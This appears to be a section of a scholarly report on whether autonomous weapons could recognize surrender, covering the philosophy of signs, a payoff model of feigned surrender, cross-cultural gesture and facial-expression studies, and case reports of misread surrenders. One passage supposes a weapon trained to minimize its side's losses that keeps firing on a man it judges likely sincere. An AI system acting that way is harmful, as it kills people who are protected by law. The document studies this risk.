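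The seated soldiers may not need a shared convention. In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, Strawson (1964) agreed with Austin that shouting "Kamerad!" and throwing up one's arms in front of a bayonet had become a conventional act, but he denied that all such acts work by convention. Someone who tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin has given a warning without relying on any special rule about warnings. The speaker only has to be completely open about the intention, and the skater has to grasp it.

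Opponents who see men put their rifles out of reach and sit down in plain view could probably work out that the men are surrendering. They could not work out the meaning of an arbitrary signal, such as a coloured panel explained only in the other army's manual. Signs that involve giving up the means to fight should therefore be easier to understand across cultures than signs that only symbolize surrender.

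A signal that both sides use can cause more trouble than an unfamiliar one. Under both Sparrow's account and the legal definitions, the defenders of Rangiriri did not surrender if they raised their white flag to ask for talks. The best argument for the British reading, that the flag meant surrender, is a weak one based on Strawson's remark about bridge. He says that a player who lets slip the word "redouble" without meaning it may be held to have redoubled, because "forms can take charge" when the play is strict. But Strawson considered this a deviant case even in bridge, where the players have all agreed to the same rules, and the two sides at Rangiriri had no such agreement about the flag.

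### Real intentions and reasonable opponents

Buchan's test, like Article 41, depends on what a reasonable opponent would discern. Someone who takes this view can argue that Sparrow asks for too much, because soldiers cannot see intentions either. They see a man drop his rifle and raise his hands, and the law determines what follows.

The two approaches give different answers when a person's appearance does not match their intention. A man whose sincere surrender is hidden by smoke has every intention that Sparrow requires, but a gunner who fires at him breaks no rule. The Iraqi officer at Khafji did not intend to give up, but his enemies had to hold their fire until he drew his pistol. If developers labelled both cases by what the men intended, a program would have to learn a difference that was not in its data. Labels based on what a reasonable opponent should have recognized would avoid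 this.

Sparrow's best reply is that the reasonable opponent is a human being. People have a powerful capacity to "read minds", which he attributes to millennia of primate evolution. A standard based on what such a person would discern therefore assumes this ability. The ability matters most when a sign is unfamiliar, because the list of signs is open-ended and an observer has to work out what somebody is trying to do. A man who puts down his rifle to surrender may, for a second or two, move exactly like one who puts it down because it has jammed and he wants the grenade beside it.

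A defender of the legal view can answer that the standard applies to the judgment, not the mental process behind it. If, as Grice argues, people infer one another's intentions from common usage and context, a machine could in principle use the same evidence, perhaps by inferring intentions probabilistically. Sparrow concedes that he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognize surrender. In 2015 he predicted that this would remain difficult for perhaps several decades, but his forecast rested partly on the limits of computer vision at the time and now deserves less weight than his argument about context.

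The legal view gives developers the better label, but Sparrow seems right that nobody could apply that label reliably from a list of gestures. His objection is strongest where deceit is common.

### How feigned surrenders endanger honest ones

Sparrow describes perfidy as an attempt to gain a military advantage from the laws of war in a way that would undercut respect for them if it became common. A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose soldiers feign a share *q* of all surrender signs. An opponent who honours a genuine sign gains *B*, mainly because the fighting stops and fewer of his side die. If he honours a feigned one, he is ambushed and loses *L*. Ignoring the sign and continuing to fire has a payoff of zero.

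If *q* is the share of signs that are feigned, *B* the gain from honouring a sincere sign and *L* the loss from honouring a feigned one, then honouring a sign is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* on average. This is positive when *q* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 1 and *L* is 4, the limit is 20%. When 10 of every 100 signs are feigned, an army that honours them all gains 90 and loses 40, a net gain of 50. When 30 are feigned, it gains 70 and loses 120, a net loss of 50. An army that cared only about its own losses would then do better to ignore every white cloth and pair of raised hands, although 70 of the 100 people showing them were sincere.

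*q* can reach the limit even if no more soldiers feign surrender. Suppose 90 soldiers would surrender honestly and 10 would feign it, but then news spreads that prisoners are being shot. If 50 of the honest soldiers decide to fight on, 10 of the remaining 50 signs are feigned, and *q* doubles from 10% to 20%. In practice, the share that soldiers believe to be feigned also matters, and a single well-known ambush could raise it a great deal.

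Past the limit, the opponent no longer prefers to honour the sign, so it is not a convention in Lewis's sense. Lewis had in mind situations in which people mostly want the same thing. He would not count a style of dress as a convention if many party guests hoped a few others would get it wrong so they could sneer at those who did. A soldier who plans to feign surrender is in a similar position, because his trick works only while everybody else keeps to the rule. Lewis thought the highway patrol made little difference to which side of the road Americans drive on, since they would keep to the right anyway. Surrender needs more enforcement. Sparrow says that all sides have very strong reasons to punish perfidy, including, presumably, the side whose soldiers commit it.

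He also expects that a weapon unable to recognize perfidy would encourage it. Soldiers could signal surrender whenever the weapon came near, resume fighting once it had gone, and might never be punished unless it had recorded them. An army might mind losing a machine much less than losing a platoon. If *L* were only 0.25, honouring signs would be worthwhile until 80% of them were feigned. But feigned surrender would probably become more common if it were easy and safe.

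### Why the duty does not depend on the odds

Soldiers may not legally make this calculation. Article 41 contains no exception for wars in which many surrenders are feigned, and Article 40 prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. *Targeting people*, by the organization Article 36, lists that prohibition alongside an attacker's duty to do everything feasible to verify that targets are not protected. Both rules still apply when the enemy has a reputation for deceit.

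One reason is that the calculation leaves out the person who is surrendering. If his life counted for 5 on the same scale, honouring a genuine sign would be worth 6 and the limit would rise from 20% to 60%. His safety would still depend on how often strangers had lied. Sparrow considers the view that soldiers owe their precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake, not just to non-combatants in general. On that view, someone who surrenders honestly cannot lose protection because other people abused it.

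There is also a practical reason to accept surrenders. A unit that refuses them may protect itself, but it teaches the enemy to fight to the end, which puts other units on its own side in more danger. The law instead lowers *q* by punishing perfidy, and lowers *L* by allowing captors to stay under cover and order people to come forward. If *L* fell from 4 to 1, the limit would rise to 50%.

Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack someone who appears to be surrendering when it is reasonable to conclude that the surrender is feigned. But he argues that if a unit puts up its hands, opens fire and later puts up its hands again, an attacker would have to be extremely confident that both surrenders were feigned. The shots might have come from one man who had not heard the order to give up.

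A recognizer could adopt the forbidden calculation without anyone writing it down. Suppose developers trained a weapon to minimize its own side's average losses, with *B* at 1 and *L* at 4, and it correctly judged that a man was 75% likely to be sincere. Honouring his sign would be worth 0.75 − 1, or −0.25, so the weapon would keep firing. Better calibration would not help, because the estimate was already right. Developers would have to build in the duty to spare him as a limit on what the weapon may do, rather than as another loss for it to weigh.

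## Studies of gestures and expressions across cultures

If a stranger can work out what it means to put down a rifle and sit, but not what a coloured panel means, ordinary gestures should show a similar pattern. Linguists and psychologists have spent decades finding out which gestures people share and which belong to a single region, and arguing over whether any posture or facial expression means the same thing everywhere. Very little of this work concerns war, so it bears on surrender only indirectly.

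### Which gestures people share

The best-known field survey is *Gestures* (1979), by Desmond Morris, Peter Collett, Peter Marsh and colleagues. They questioned 1,200 people in public places in 40 European cities about 20 gestures, none of them a sign of surrender. People across much of the continent knew some of the gestures, including the thumbs-up, the thumbed nose and the ring made with thumb and forefinger. Others, such as flicking the teeth or touching the ear, were mostly Italian. The choice of cities weighted some cultures far more than others, so the survey is a better guide to where a gesture is used than to how common it is across Europe.

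Boundaries between gestures can be sharp. People in southern Italy, as in Greece, toss the head back to say no, while Italians north of Naples shake it. The boundaries also follow history more than distance. In southern Italy, flicking the fingers under the chin also means no. UEFAP's *REGIONAL SIGNALS*, a text by Morris on a teaching site, says that Tunisians use it as an insult, as the French do, although Italy is much closer. French rule in Tunisia until 1956 is the likely reason. Armies may have passed on their customs in the same way, although Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, both once largely under French rule, still disagree about the white flag.

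David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang gave people from several world regions a fixed list of messages, asked for a gesture to express each one, and checked the results with viewers from the same region. Humintell's *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Emblematic Gestures* (2013), a summary from the company where Matsumoto directs research, says that the gestures shared between regions tended to carry more basic messages than the others. Every region had gestures for insults. Humintell's *Searching for Universal Gestures* adds that the most widely shared gestures drew on physical forms that everyone knows, such as body parts that people find disgusting.

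This is mildly encouraging for raised hands, since the message is basic and everyone has hands to show. But the same study found a gesture for "hunger" only in East Asia, one for "apology" only in South Asia, and one for "day after tomorrow" only in the Middle East. People everywhere get hungry and most could probably mime it, so the result presumably means that participants elsewhere did not agree closely enough on one gesture for the researchers to count it. A need that everyone has may therefore lack an agreed sign, and this could also be true of the need to surrender.

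Some communities use far fewer conventional gestures than others. In a study published in 1941, the anthropologist David Efron recorded more than 100 among Italians in New York but only six among Jews from Eastern Europe. It is hard to say how far this holds worldwide, because researchers have published roughly 100 collections of current gestures, while the world has more than 6,000 languages. The most thorough collections cover Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, French and English speakers. *Emblems* (2022), a review of the field, calls the global coverage patchy.

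Kita (2009), in *Cross-cultural variation of speech-accompanying gesture*, identified four sources of difference between cultures: conventions about what a gesture means, how people think about space, how their language describes it, and local rules about gesturing, including what is polite and how much room the hands take up. Even a complete dictionary of gestures would therefore leave out some of the variation. For example, someone who has learned to gesture close to the body might make a standard sign too small for an enemy to see.

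A gesture's meaning can also vary within one community. Robert Barakat, who catalogued Arabic gestures in 1973, noted that men, women and different age groups may use the same hand shape to mean different things. In the same year, Joel Sherzer published a study of the Cuna people of Panama, who point with their lips, and described nine meanings of the gesture. He found them by watching conversations, whereas a questionnaire might have recorded only one.

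Some gestures have spread between cultures. Morris and colleagues traced the popularity of the thumbs-up in Europe to American influence after the Second World War, not to ancient Rome. Other gestures have stayed regional, such as the chin flick, which has lasted for centuries without reaching England. Nobody seems to have measured whether raised hands are spreading as a sign of surrender, though films and news footage have probably taught the sign to many people. If so, the people least likely to know it are those with the least access to films and news footage, and some wars are fought where these people live.

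### Noticing that something is a signal

Before working out what a gesture means, an observer has to notice that it is a gesture. *Emblems and Improvised Gestures are Structured to Guide their Own Detection* (2024) tests whether conventional gestures make this easier. The researchers collected 271 of them from 30 countries and asked five people, who did not know the hypothesis, to rate from 0 to 10 how odd each movement would look if it were not a gesture. The average score was 8.4, and 259 of the 271 scored above 5. About half of those involved repetition, as waving does.

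The 12 exceptions looked like things people do anyway, such as scratching the head, crossing the arms or standing with hands on hips. Some may be inconspicuous on purpose. One, a scratch under the eye, can warn a friend that somebody nearby is stealing.

Nobody rated signs of surrender in this way, but some scores are fairly easy to guess. People seldom hold both hands high and empty for long, so even an observer unfamiliar with the convention would probably realize that the person was trying to communicate. Sitting, kneeling and lying down are ordinary actions, and soldiers in battle also lie down to take cover. A white cloth on a fence could be laundry, but a cloth that someone waves back and forth is much harder to mistake, because the repetition serves no other purpose.

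In a second experiment, 80 adults from the United States and Britain steered a robot around a grid on a screen. In some rounds they had to reach a control panel. In others they had to use the robot's movements to show a partner, who would see only the robot and the panels, that they were sending an alert. They had no agreed code and received no feedback, but when sending an alert they still tended to move in ways that a player heading for a panel would not.

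This supports Strawson's view that people can communicate an intention without a convention, and it suggests that a soldier who knows no accepted sign could improvise one. But the conditions favored success. The players had time to think, and the researchers excluded 37 others under rules that removed anyone who misunderstood what their partner could see. A frightened man in a trench can easily make that mistake, for instance by not realizing that the parapet hides his hands.

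### Raised arms as a sign of victory

If some posture of submission were innate, armies would not need to agree on it. Some evidence about innate postures comes from judo. For *The spontaneous expression of pride and shame* (2008), Jessica Tracy and Matsumoto examined 140 athletes from more than 30 countries who had just won or lost matches at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The British Psychological Society reports that 53 of them were blind, including 12 who had been blind from birth and could never have copied a posture by sight.

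Winning athletes tilted their heads back, expanded their chests and raised their arms. Losers slumped their shoulders and narrowed their chests. Sighted winners' most intense movements were extending and raising their arms. Penn State's *Pride*, a textbook chapter, lists raised arms, fists and expanded chests among the displays of winners who were blind from birth.

Of these athletes' postures, the one most likely to be innate follows victory, but it is close to the posture soldiers use to surrender. Fists and an expanded chest may distinguish a man celebrating from one giving up, but they are hard to see from several hundred metres away or in a coarse thermal image. A program that had learned "both arms above the head" as the sign of surrender could misread fighters cheering a successful shot.

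Tracy, Shariff and colleagues found in *Cross-Cultural Evidence That the Nonverbal Expression of Pride Is an Automatic Status Signal* that both North American students and villagers in Fiji associated pride displays with high status. A 2026 review, *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, reports that people in isolated communities in Burkina Faso and Fiji recognized pride reliably, though recognition rates are generally somewhat lower outside the West. If raised arms naturally express pride, their use in surrender must be at least partly conventional.

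The losers' slump is a better candidate for a natural sign of defeat, but it would make a poor signal. According to the BPS, sighted athletes from North America and Western Europe tended to conceal it, presumably because their cultures expect people to look confident whatever happens. Scientific American's *Olympic Gold Medal* says that athletes blind from birth showed the strongest response to losing, which fits the idea that sighted people learn to suppress it. The comparison is only suggestive, because it included just 12 such athletes, and fewer from any one culture. Exhausted people also slump, and most soldiers would be exhausted after a battle, whichever side had won.

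Losing a match is also different from submitting. Judo fighters may have an innate way of displaying defeat after a loss, but they rely on a convention when they need the opponent to stop. They tap the opponent or the mat at least twice, a rule that an observer could not infer from how losers behave.

A lowered head is equally unreliable. Researchers found that the Mayangna, a small-scale society in Nicaragua with little exposure to North American culture, saw faces tilted downwards as dominant. The researchers attribute this to a visual illusion in which the tilt makes the eyebrows appear to frown. Emma Young, writing for the BPS, suggests that the tilt itself may look threatening, because people lean their heads forward when they charge. She also cautions against calling the effect universal without more research. Whichever explanation is right, an observer could mistake a bowed head for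 aggression.

### A frightened face that others read as a threat

Psychologists disagree about what faces express. Basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions, including fear and anger, produce recognizable expressions in everyone. Behavioural ecologists think people use facial displays to influence others, and that a display's meaning depends on the situation. In their view, a pout may follow an injury, or it may be part of a flirtation or a confidence trick.

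The classic evidence that emotional facial expressions are universal came from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts how the psychologist Paul Ekman asked people there, whose society had no writing, to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans identified the expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably identified expressions posed by Americans.

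Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, worked in the same country and got a very different result for one face. Western viewers usually read this face, with its wide eyes and open mouth, as showing fear and a readiness to submit. The researchers spoke the local language and had long experience in the Trobriand Islands, where people live by gardening and fishing. They showed six faces together to 72 children and adolescents aged 9 to 15. Half had to pick the person who felt a particular emotion, and the other half picked the person who wanted to do something, such as threaten or submit. Participants could also say that the right face was missing or that they did not know.

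When asked which face showed someone making a threat, 69% of participants pointed to the gasping face and only 6% to the scowl that Western theory predicts. For submission, 11% chose the gasping face.

The team then repeated the test in a different form, with 58 Trobriand adolescents and 58 from a school in Madrid. Each heard a story about an aggressor and picked from four photographs the face of the person about to attack, so random guessing would select each face 25% of the time. Of the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The share choosing the gasping face was almost identical on two widely separated Trobriand islands, at 77% and 79%. The scowl was the most common choice in Madrid, but only 47% picked it.

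This disagreement would be especially dangerous during a surrender, because a soldier whose face shows terror might look to some opponents as if he is about to attack. Crivelli and colleagues also mention reports of similar displays elsewhere, including the wide-eyed faces that Māori haka performers use to frighten an audience.

The experiments have clear limits. They used only still photographs of white Westerners. The participants were young, although Crivelli and colleagues point out that researchers on the other side of the debate have also relied on children. Most importantly, the tests measured what people thought a face meant and did not record anyone making that face during a fight. A Trobriand adult facing real people in a dangerous situation might use posture, voice and circumstances to interpret them correctly.

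Critics have also challenged the wider conclusion. In an article by Suttie (2017), Tracy replied that a great many studies in all kinds of cultures support a universal element in emotional expression. Another psychologist, Disa Sauter, questioned whether Crivelli's findings were consistent with one another.

### How the question changes the answer

Part of the dispute comes from how researchers test recognition. In a forced-choice test, the viewer picks from a short list of emotions. Suppose the list has six, and a viewer sees a gasping face meant to show fear but doesn't know what it means. If she rules out happiness, sadness and disgust and guesses among the other three, she will be right a third of the time, twice the rate for pure guessing. A large group of such viewers would score well above chance, although none of them had recognized fear.

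Witkower (2021) argues that if people in isolated societies identify an expression more often than they would by guessing, and could not have learned it from the West, the ability is probably shared by all humans. The argument is reasonable, but the standard is easy to meet. In Crivelli's first experiment, 39% of the Trobrianders asked to find a frightened person chose the gasping face, more than chose any other. This result alone could have counted as some support for the Western view, but 56% chose the same face when asked to find an angry person.

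Recognition of expressions can also differ widely between two industrialized countries. Penn State describes a 1989 study by Matsumoto and Ekman in which Americans correctly identified photographs of fear 71% of the time and Japanese participants 31%. About half of the Japanese answers were "surprise". With six emotions to choose from, 31% is above chance, so the figure could be evidence that Japanese viewers recognize fear or that they mostly do not.

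People judge facial expressions differently when researchers don't give them a list of emotion words. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Americans and Himba herders in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles. The Himba did not sort the faces as basic emotion theory predicts, and they often described what a person was doing, such as looking or laughing, instead of naming a feeling. Supplying emotion words brought their sorting somewhat closer to the expected pattern, so the words had helped produce that pattern in earlier tests.

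The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, gave similar answers. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, six participants mentioned vision when they described the gasping face, and four did so for a face with wide eyes. Neither number exceeded chance. These participants may have been describing what they saw, since someone who has not learned to connect wide eyes with fear would see a man looking at something.

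*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* traces the change of opinion to the 2010s, when psychologists began to worry about narrow samples and about using Western laboratory methods in other societies. The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), which used no questionnaires. Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to find expressions in online videos from many countries. Particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of event, such as weddings or fireworks, in different parts of the world.

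Cowen's study addresses the objection to posed photographs, and its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture invents its own expressions. But the network learned to label faces from the judgments of English-speaking viewers. The study could therefore show that faces those viewers would call angry appear in similar settings elsewhere, but not that people there would read them as angry. Fear was not among the 16 expressions, so the study did not test the Trobriand result on the gasping face. The two bodies of evidence are compatible because people may make broadly similar faces in similar situations and still disagree about a stranger's face when they see it without the situation.

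A developer who asks labellers to mark each clip "surrendering" or "not surrendering" is running a forced-choice test with two options. Labellers who were guessing would agree with each other half the time, and they can infer from the question that surrender is a likely answer. The developer could find out how many think of surrender unprompted by first asking some of them to describe the clip in their own words.

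### What can be inferred about surrender

One search found no cross-cultural study of raised hands as a sign of surrender, although one may exist. None of the studies described above tested kneeling, lying down or showing a white cloth as signs of surrender either. Any conclusion about these signs must therefore be inferred from gestures and expressions that serve other purposes.

Raised, open hands have the best support as a sign of surrender. They are visible from a distance, unlike most ordinary movements, and they show that the hands hold no weapon, so people with no shared convention have some chance of understanding them. It is unknown how good that chance is. Athletes also raise their arms in victory, which is a reason to look for open palms, discarded weapons and a slow approach as well.

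A white cloth doesn't show that a person is unarmed, and none of the evidence for innate displays applies to it, so recognizing it as a sign of surrender probably depends almost entirely on having learned the convention. Kneeling and lying down do make it harder to fight, at least for someone without a weapon within reach. But people also kneel to pray or to shoot, so an observer would need to see where the weapon went and what happened just before the person knelt.

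Facial expression deserves very little weight. Even someone who believes expressions are universal would have to accept error rates that are tolerable in a psychology experiment but disastrous for a soldier deciding whether to fire. Distance makes the problem worse. Crivelli and colleagues note that observers have recorded the threatening gasp only at close range, and that Trobrianders seem to threaten from farther away with a high, undulating scream. The same scream can announce very good news, and listeners rely on context to tell which is meant.

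These inferences assume that findings about villagers, students and athletes also apply to people in combat, which is doubtful. Most of the comparisons treat a country or region as a culture. Soldiers also belong to an army, and training may give two professional soldiers from different continents more similar ideas of how to surrender than either shares with civilians at home. A survey of civilians could therefore underestimate how well regular troops understand each other. It would be a better guide to encounters between troops and civilians, or between troops and an untrained militia.

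Nobody knows much about how people make these signs under fire, either. The athletes are the closest comparison because their reactions were spontaneous, but they were in no danger from the people watching. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* recommends living in a community for a long time and taking part in its daily life to observe natural behaviour in many situations, but researchers can't study surrender that way. Combat footage is the obvious substitute, but it mostly shows surrenders that someone noticed and survived long enough to film.

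A more useful study would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could film soldiers and civilians in several countries showing, without prompting, how they would surrender to an enemy who did not speak their language. They would then show the videos to people from the other countries at realistic distances, mixed with clips of people celebrating, praying and taking cover, and ask what each person was doing before offering any list of answers. Scoring each sign separately for each pair of groups would show which signs strangers understand, and whether one group misreads the other's signs more often than the reverse.

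## Case reports of surrenders misread, missed or disbelieved

Reports of real surrenders that went wrong are the closest thing we have to evidence of how people read these signs under fire. A surrender can fail because the two sides use different conventions, or because the observer misses the sign or does not believe it. Most of the reports come from the side that fired, and few include anything from the people who were trying to surrender.

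### Different conventions

During the battle for Goose Green in the Falkland Islands in May 1982, Argentine soldiers showed a white flag. Lieutenant Jim Barry, who commanded a platoon in D Company of the British 2nd Battalion, Parachute Regiment, took it as an offer of surrender and went forward with some of his men to accept. Fighting continued around them, and Argentine fire killed Barry and two others.

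Nobody has settled why the Argentines fired. The American Deskbook, which Buchan quotes, suggests that one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not, and that the second group may not have known about the flag. ParaData, an online archive on British airborne forces, says instead that Barry thought the Argentines were surrendering, while they thought he was. Fire from British troops on Darwin Hill added to the confusion. If ParaData is right, the two sides disagreed about who was surrendering rather than about what a white flag means.

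Events earlier the same day count against reading this as a clash of conventions, which it would be on the Deskbook's view that a white flag is only a request to talk. In Arthur's *Above All Courage*, the commander of D Company describes white flags going up "all over the place" at Boca House, an Argentine position that his men had been hitting with machine guns while another company fired missiles. He watched through field glasses and judged that the defenders had had enough. His company waited about twenty minutes for permission to advance, and a corporal then insisted on going first because the commander was too valuable to risk, but the surrender turned out to be genuine.

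The same British company had already read the same sign from the same army correctly. The circumstances probably made the difference. At Boca House the British had time to watch, six machine guns covering the position, and a long lull in the firing. Barry had much less of this. The next day more than 900 Argentines, still fully armed, came out of the settlement to surrender to three small platoons. Their weapons alone would have suggested a counterattack, but the British had gone there to organize the surrender and knew what they were looking at.

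The evidence about Barry's death is thin. His company commander did not see it, because he was preparing to attack a schoolhouse when he heard the news. The Deskbook reports that three men went forward, while the commander mentions four survivors as well as the dead. None of these accounts comes from the Argentines who fired.

At American checkpoints in Iraq in 2003, soldiers gave the signals and civilians had to interpret them. The evidence that drivers misunderstood orders in English is stronger than the evidence that they misread a raised palm, which is disputed. Even so, the checkpoints are the clearest case of a cultural difference contributing to deaths.

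Language also affected whether Japanese soldiers in the Pacific offered to surrender at all during the Second World War. American forces dropped leaflets that soldiers could use as passes. Early versions used the words "I surrender", which were shameful to men who were instructed in their field code to die rather than become prisoners. Later versions used "I cease resistance" instead and included a message in English telling American soldiers to treat the bearer humanely, so neither side needed to know the other's customs.

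More Japanese soldiers surrendered in the last months of the war, but by then many were starving and plainly losing. Some Allied troops, expecting a trick, shot men who tried to surrender. This makes it hard to tell how much the new wording achieved. It addressed soldiers' shame about surrendering, a problem that better observers could not have solved because a soldier too ashamed to surrender gives no sign to observe.

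The Coalition also used leaflets to define a sign in advance during the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Pentagon report that the ICRC reprints as a teaching case, it warned Iraqi soldiers that their vehicles were targets but promised not to attack men who abandoned them. When mines trapped a column leaving Kuwait City on 27 February, most of the soldiers got out and fled into the desert. The Pentagon maintains that none of them offered to surrender. They were probably retreating soldiers, whom the Coalition could lawfully attack, but its leaflets had made leaving a vehicle a protective sign. A pilot who had not read the leaflets could not have known this.

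### Signs that nobody perceived

Three days earlier, the American 1st Infantry Division had broken through the Iraqi front line by filling in trenches with men still inside them. Accounts differ on whether those men had given any sign of surrender. Buchan writes that they had sought to surrender. The Pentagon report, the only source he quotes on the incident, says that the operation did not involve an offer of surrender, and Time reported in 1991 that the trapped men had refused to give up. Buchan's version has the least documentary support of the three, but the Pentagon could know only about offers its soldiers had noticed.

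The attacking crews were poorly placed to notice surrenders. Tanks and armoured earthmovers drove along the trench line, pushing sand into it, while infantry fighting vehicles fired to cover them. The Pentagon conceded that in such an assault an attacker may not see or recognize a soldier's last-minute surrender, or may be unable to stop in time. It defended the speed of the attack on the grounds that Iraq might use chemical weapons and that a delay would have led to more Coalition deaths.

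Many Iraqis did surrender, before the division reached the trenches and while it was filling them in, and by nightfall it held hundreds of prisoners. There was no body count, and the number of dead is unknown. Colonel Lon Maggart, who commanded one of the brigades, estimated that his force had buried about 650, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tank-Plows Said to Bury Thousands of Iraqis*. Colonel Anthony Moreno, whose brigade attacked the heaviest defences, remembered arms sticking out of the sand and said that for all he knew, the dead numbered thousands. *The Wages of War*, a study of Iraqi casualties, found earlier estimates ranging from fewer than 100 to "thousands" and settled on 250 to 500.

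The Pentagon cited its large number of prisoners as evidence that it had respected surrenders. The ICRC asks students whether there might have been even more prisoners. The question is fair because the prisoners are, by definition, only the people whose signs of surrender worked. The ICRC also asks whether using a method of attack that makes surrender almost impossible amounts to refusing surrender. The judge advocate gave similar advice at von Ruchteschell's trial.

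Some of the buried men may have given no sign of surrender. On Wireless Ridge, about two weeks after Goose Green, the commander of D Company found many Argentines lying at the bottom of their trenches or inside their sleeping bags while the battle went on around them. He calls this "the ostrich factor" in Arthur. Such men are hardly fighting, but they have done nothing an attacker could recognize as giving up, and the law is unclear about how many of them it protects.

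Protective emblems can fail because nobody sees them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. MSF had given American forces the hospital's location, and the building was on their No Strike List. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) say in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that the hospital also displayed a red crescent, but MSF describes flags with its own logo.

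The crew were flying at night to support ground troops who had called for help, and believed they were attacking a building that the Taliban had seized. The American military's inquiry concluded that they did not know they were firing on a hospital. The inquiry is detailed, but the military was investigating its own conduct, and MSF asked for an independent investigation.

The attack illustrates two weaknesses that Devitt and colleagues find in the present system. The first is that the emblem can be hard to see. It is a red mark on a white background, and the infrared sensors that many pilots use at night detect heat rather than colour, so it may not show up. Dust and cloud can also hide it, and some field hospitals are only tents. The second weakness is that lists of protected sites work best when staff plan an attack in advance, but at Kunduz, and in most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks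 on hospitals in Yemen, the target came up at short notice.

Neither weakness has much to do with culture. A pilot who knew all three emblems would make the same mistake if none appeared on his screen.

Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the paper and is a researcher at the American organization CNA, has studied such errors on a much larger scale. An analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians found that in a minority, attackers had deliberately decided that the military gain justified the harm. The vast majority came from human error, in which attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. Mistaken identity often began when someone linked intelligence to the wrong place or person, or read hostile intent into ordinary behaviour.

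This is the best available evidence on how often people misjudge protected status, but it has limits here. It counts incidents, so it does not show what share of the deaths came from error. It concerns forces that were trying to follow the law and had lawyers review their strikes, so the finding would not apply to the attacks on Syrian hospitals that Devitt and colleagues describe as intentional. The victims were civilians, and most were presumably not signalling anything. The category of human error is also broad enough to include cultural mistakes. A soldier who reads hostile intent into a driver's behaviour may have misunderstood a local habit or may simply have been tired and frightened, and the analysis does not separate the two.

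### Signs perceived but not believed

At Khafji in 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol advanced to accept the surrender, Iraqis hidden in buildings on both sides of the street opened fire. The *Digest of United States Practice in International Law* records that this ambush and a separate incident involving an officer with a pistol in his boot made Coalition troops more cautious once the ground offensive began. It reports no sign that Iraqi commanders ordered such tricks and concludes that they had little effect on operations. Coalition forces took thousands of prisoners a few weeks later, which supports that conclusion.

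In 2003, Iraqis pretended to surrender in at least two ambushes that killed American marines. Jasutis and colleagues say that American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who "failed to behave correctly" while giving themselves up. Iraqis who sincerely wanted to surrender but did not know the procedure or understand the orders were therefore in more danger than before.

In Sri Lanka's civil war, trust seems to have broken down almost completely. In February 2001 the army was reporting many Tamil Tigers killed and very few captured. Its chief said the Tigers often hid armed men and suicide bombers among people who were surrendering, so few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners and they shot Tigers on sight. The simple model of feigned surrender predicts this once the share of false signs passes the limit. But the army chief commanded the soldiers doing the shooting and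 had an obvious interest in blaming the enemy. Jasutis and colleagues take both this account and the one about the marines from a commentary that the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, published in the first week of the Iraq war.

Misuse can also make soldiers distrust protective emblems. Human Rights Watch documented Iraqi forces abusing the red cross and red crescent during the 2003 ground war, which would have given American and British troops reason to doubt a real ambulance.

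Soldiers can also disbelieve a sign of surrender from people who share their language and nationality. On 15 December 2023, three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors came out of a building in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City. They had taken off their shirts, and one carried a stick with a white cloth tied to it. An Israeli soldier took them for a threat and opened fire. Two died at once, and the third ran back inside, wounded, and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered his troops to hold their fire, but when the man came out again, soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

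The Israeli army's inquiry, published later that month, described earlier chances to save the hostages. Five days before the shooting, soldiers had heard cries for help in Hebrew from a building and thought that Hamas was trying to lure them into an ambush. A drone had also filmed signs asking for help, but the army suspected a trap there too. The hostages had bared their chests to show that they carried no explosives, displayed a white cloth, written messages and called out in Hebrew. The soldiers noticed most of these signals but dismissed them because they expected deception and did not expect hostages to be walking free.

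This case is unusually well documented because the victims were Israelis. The army soon knew that they could not have been attackers, and it had to explain their deaths to its own public. If the three men had been Palestinians, there might have been no comparable inquiry, and the soldiers' first report might have been accepted.

An American helicopter crew in Iraq seems not to have doubted that the men below wanted to surrender. On 22 February 2007, near Baghdad, an Apache fired on insurgents involved in a mortar attack. The men drove off in a dump truck, the Apache attacked it, and the crew reported that the men then "came out wanting to surrender". The report does not mention what gesture they made. Headquarters replied that, according to a lawyer, the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns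 down surrendering insurgents* (2011), the crew then fired a missile that missed, chased the men to a shack and, with approval from their command, killed both of them there.

The incident became public in October 2010, when WikiLeaks released a large collection of American military logs. Adam Roberts called the lawyer's advice "dogmatic and wrong". He accepted that surrender is not always simple, but thought the real issue was whether the people on the ground had surrendered clearly and unequivocally. Claude Bruderlein, a specialist in humanitarian policy at Harvard, went further and told the Bureau that protection does not depend on the attacker's ability to take prisoners. His view conflicts with the American manual, which requires that accepting the surrender be feasible. Another expert, quoted by Channel 4, said that if the pilot thought the man was surrendering, the man was protected.

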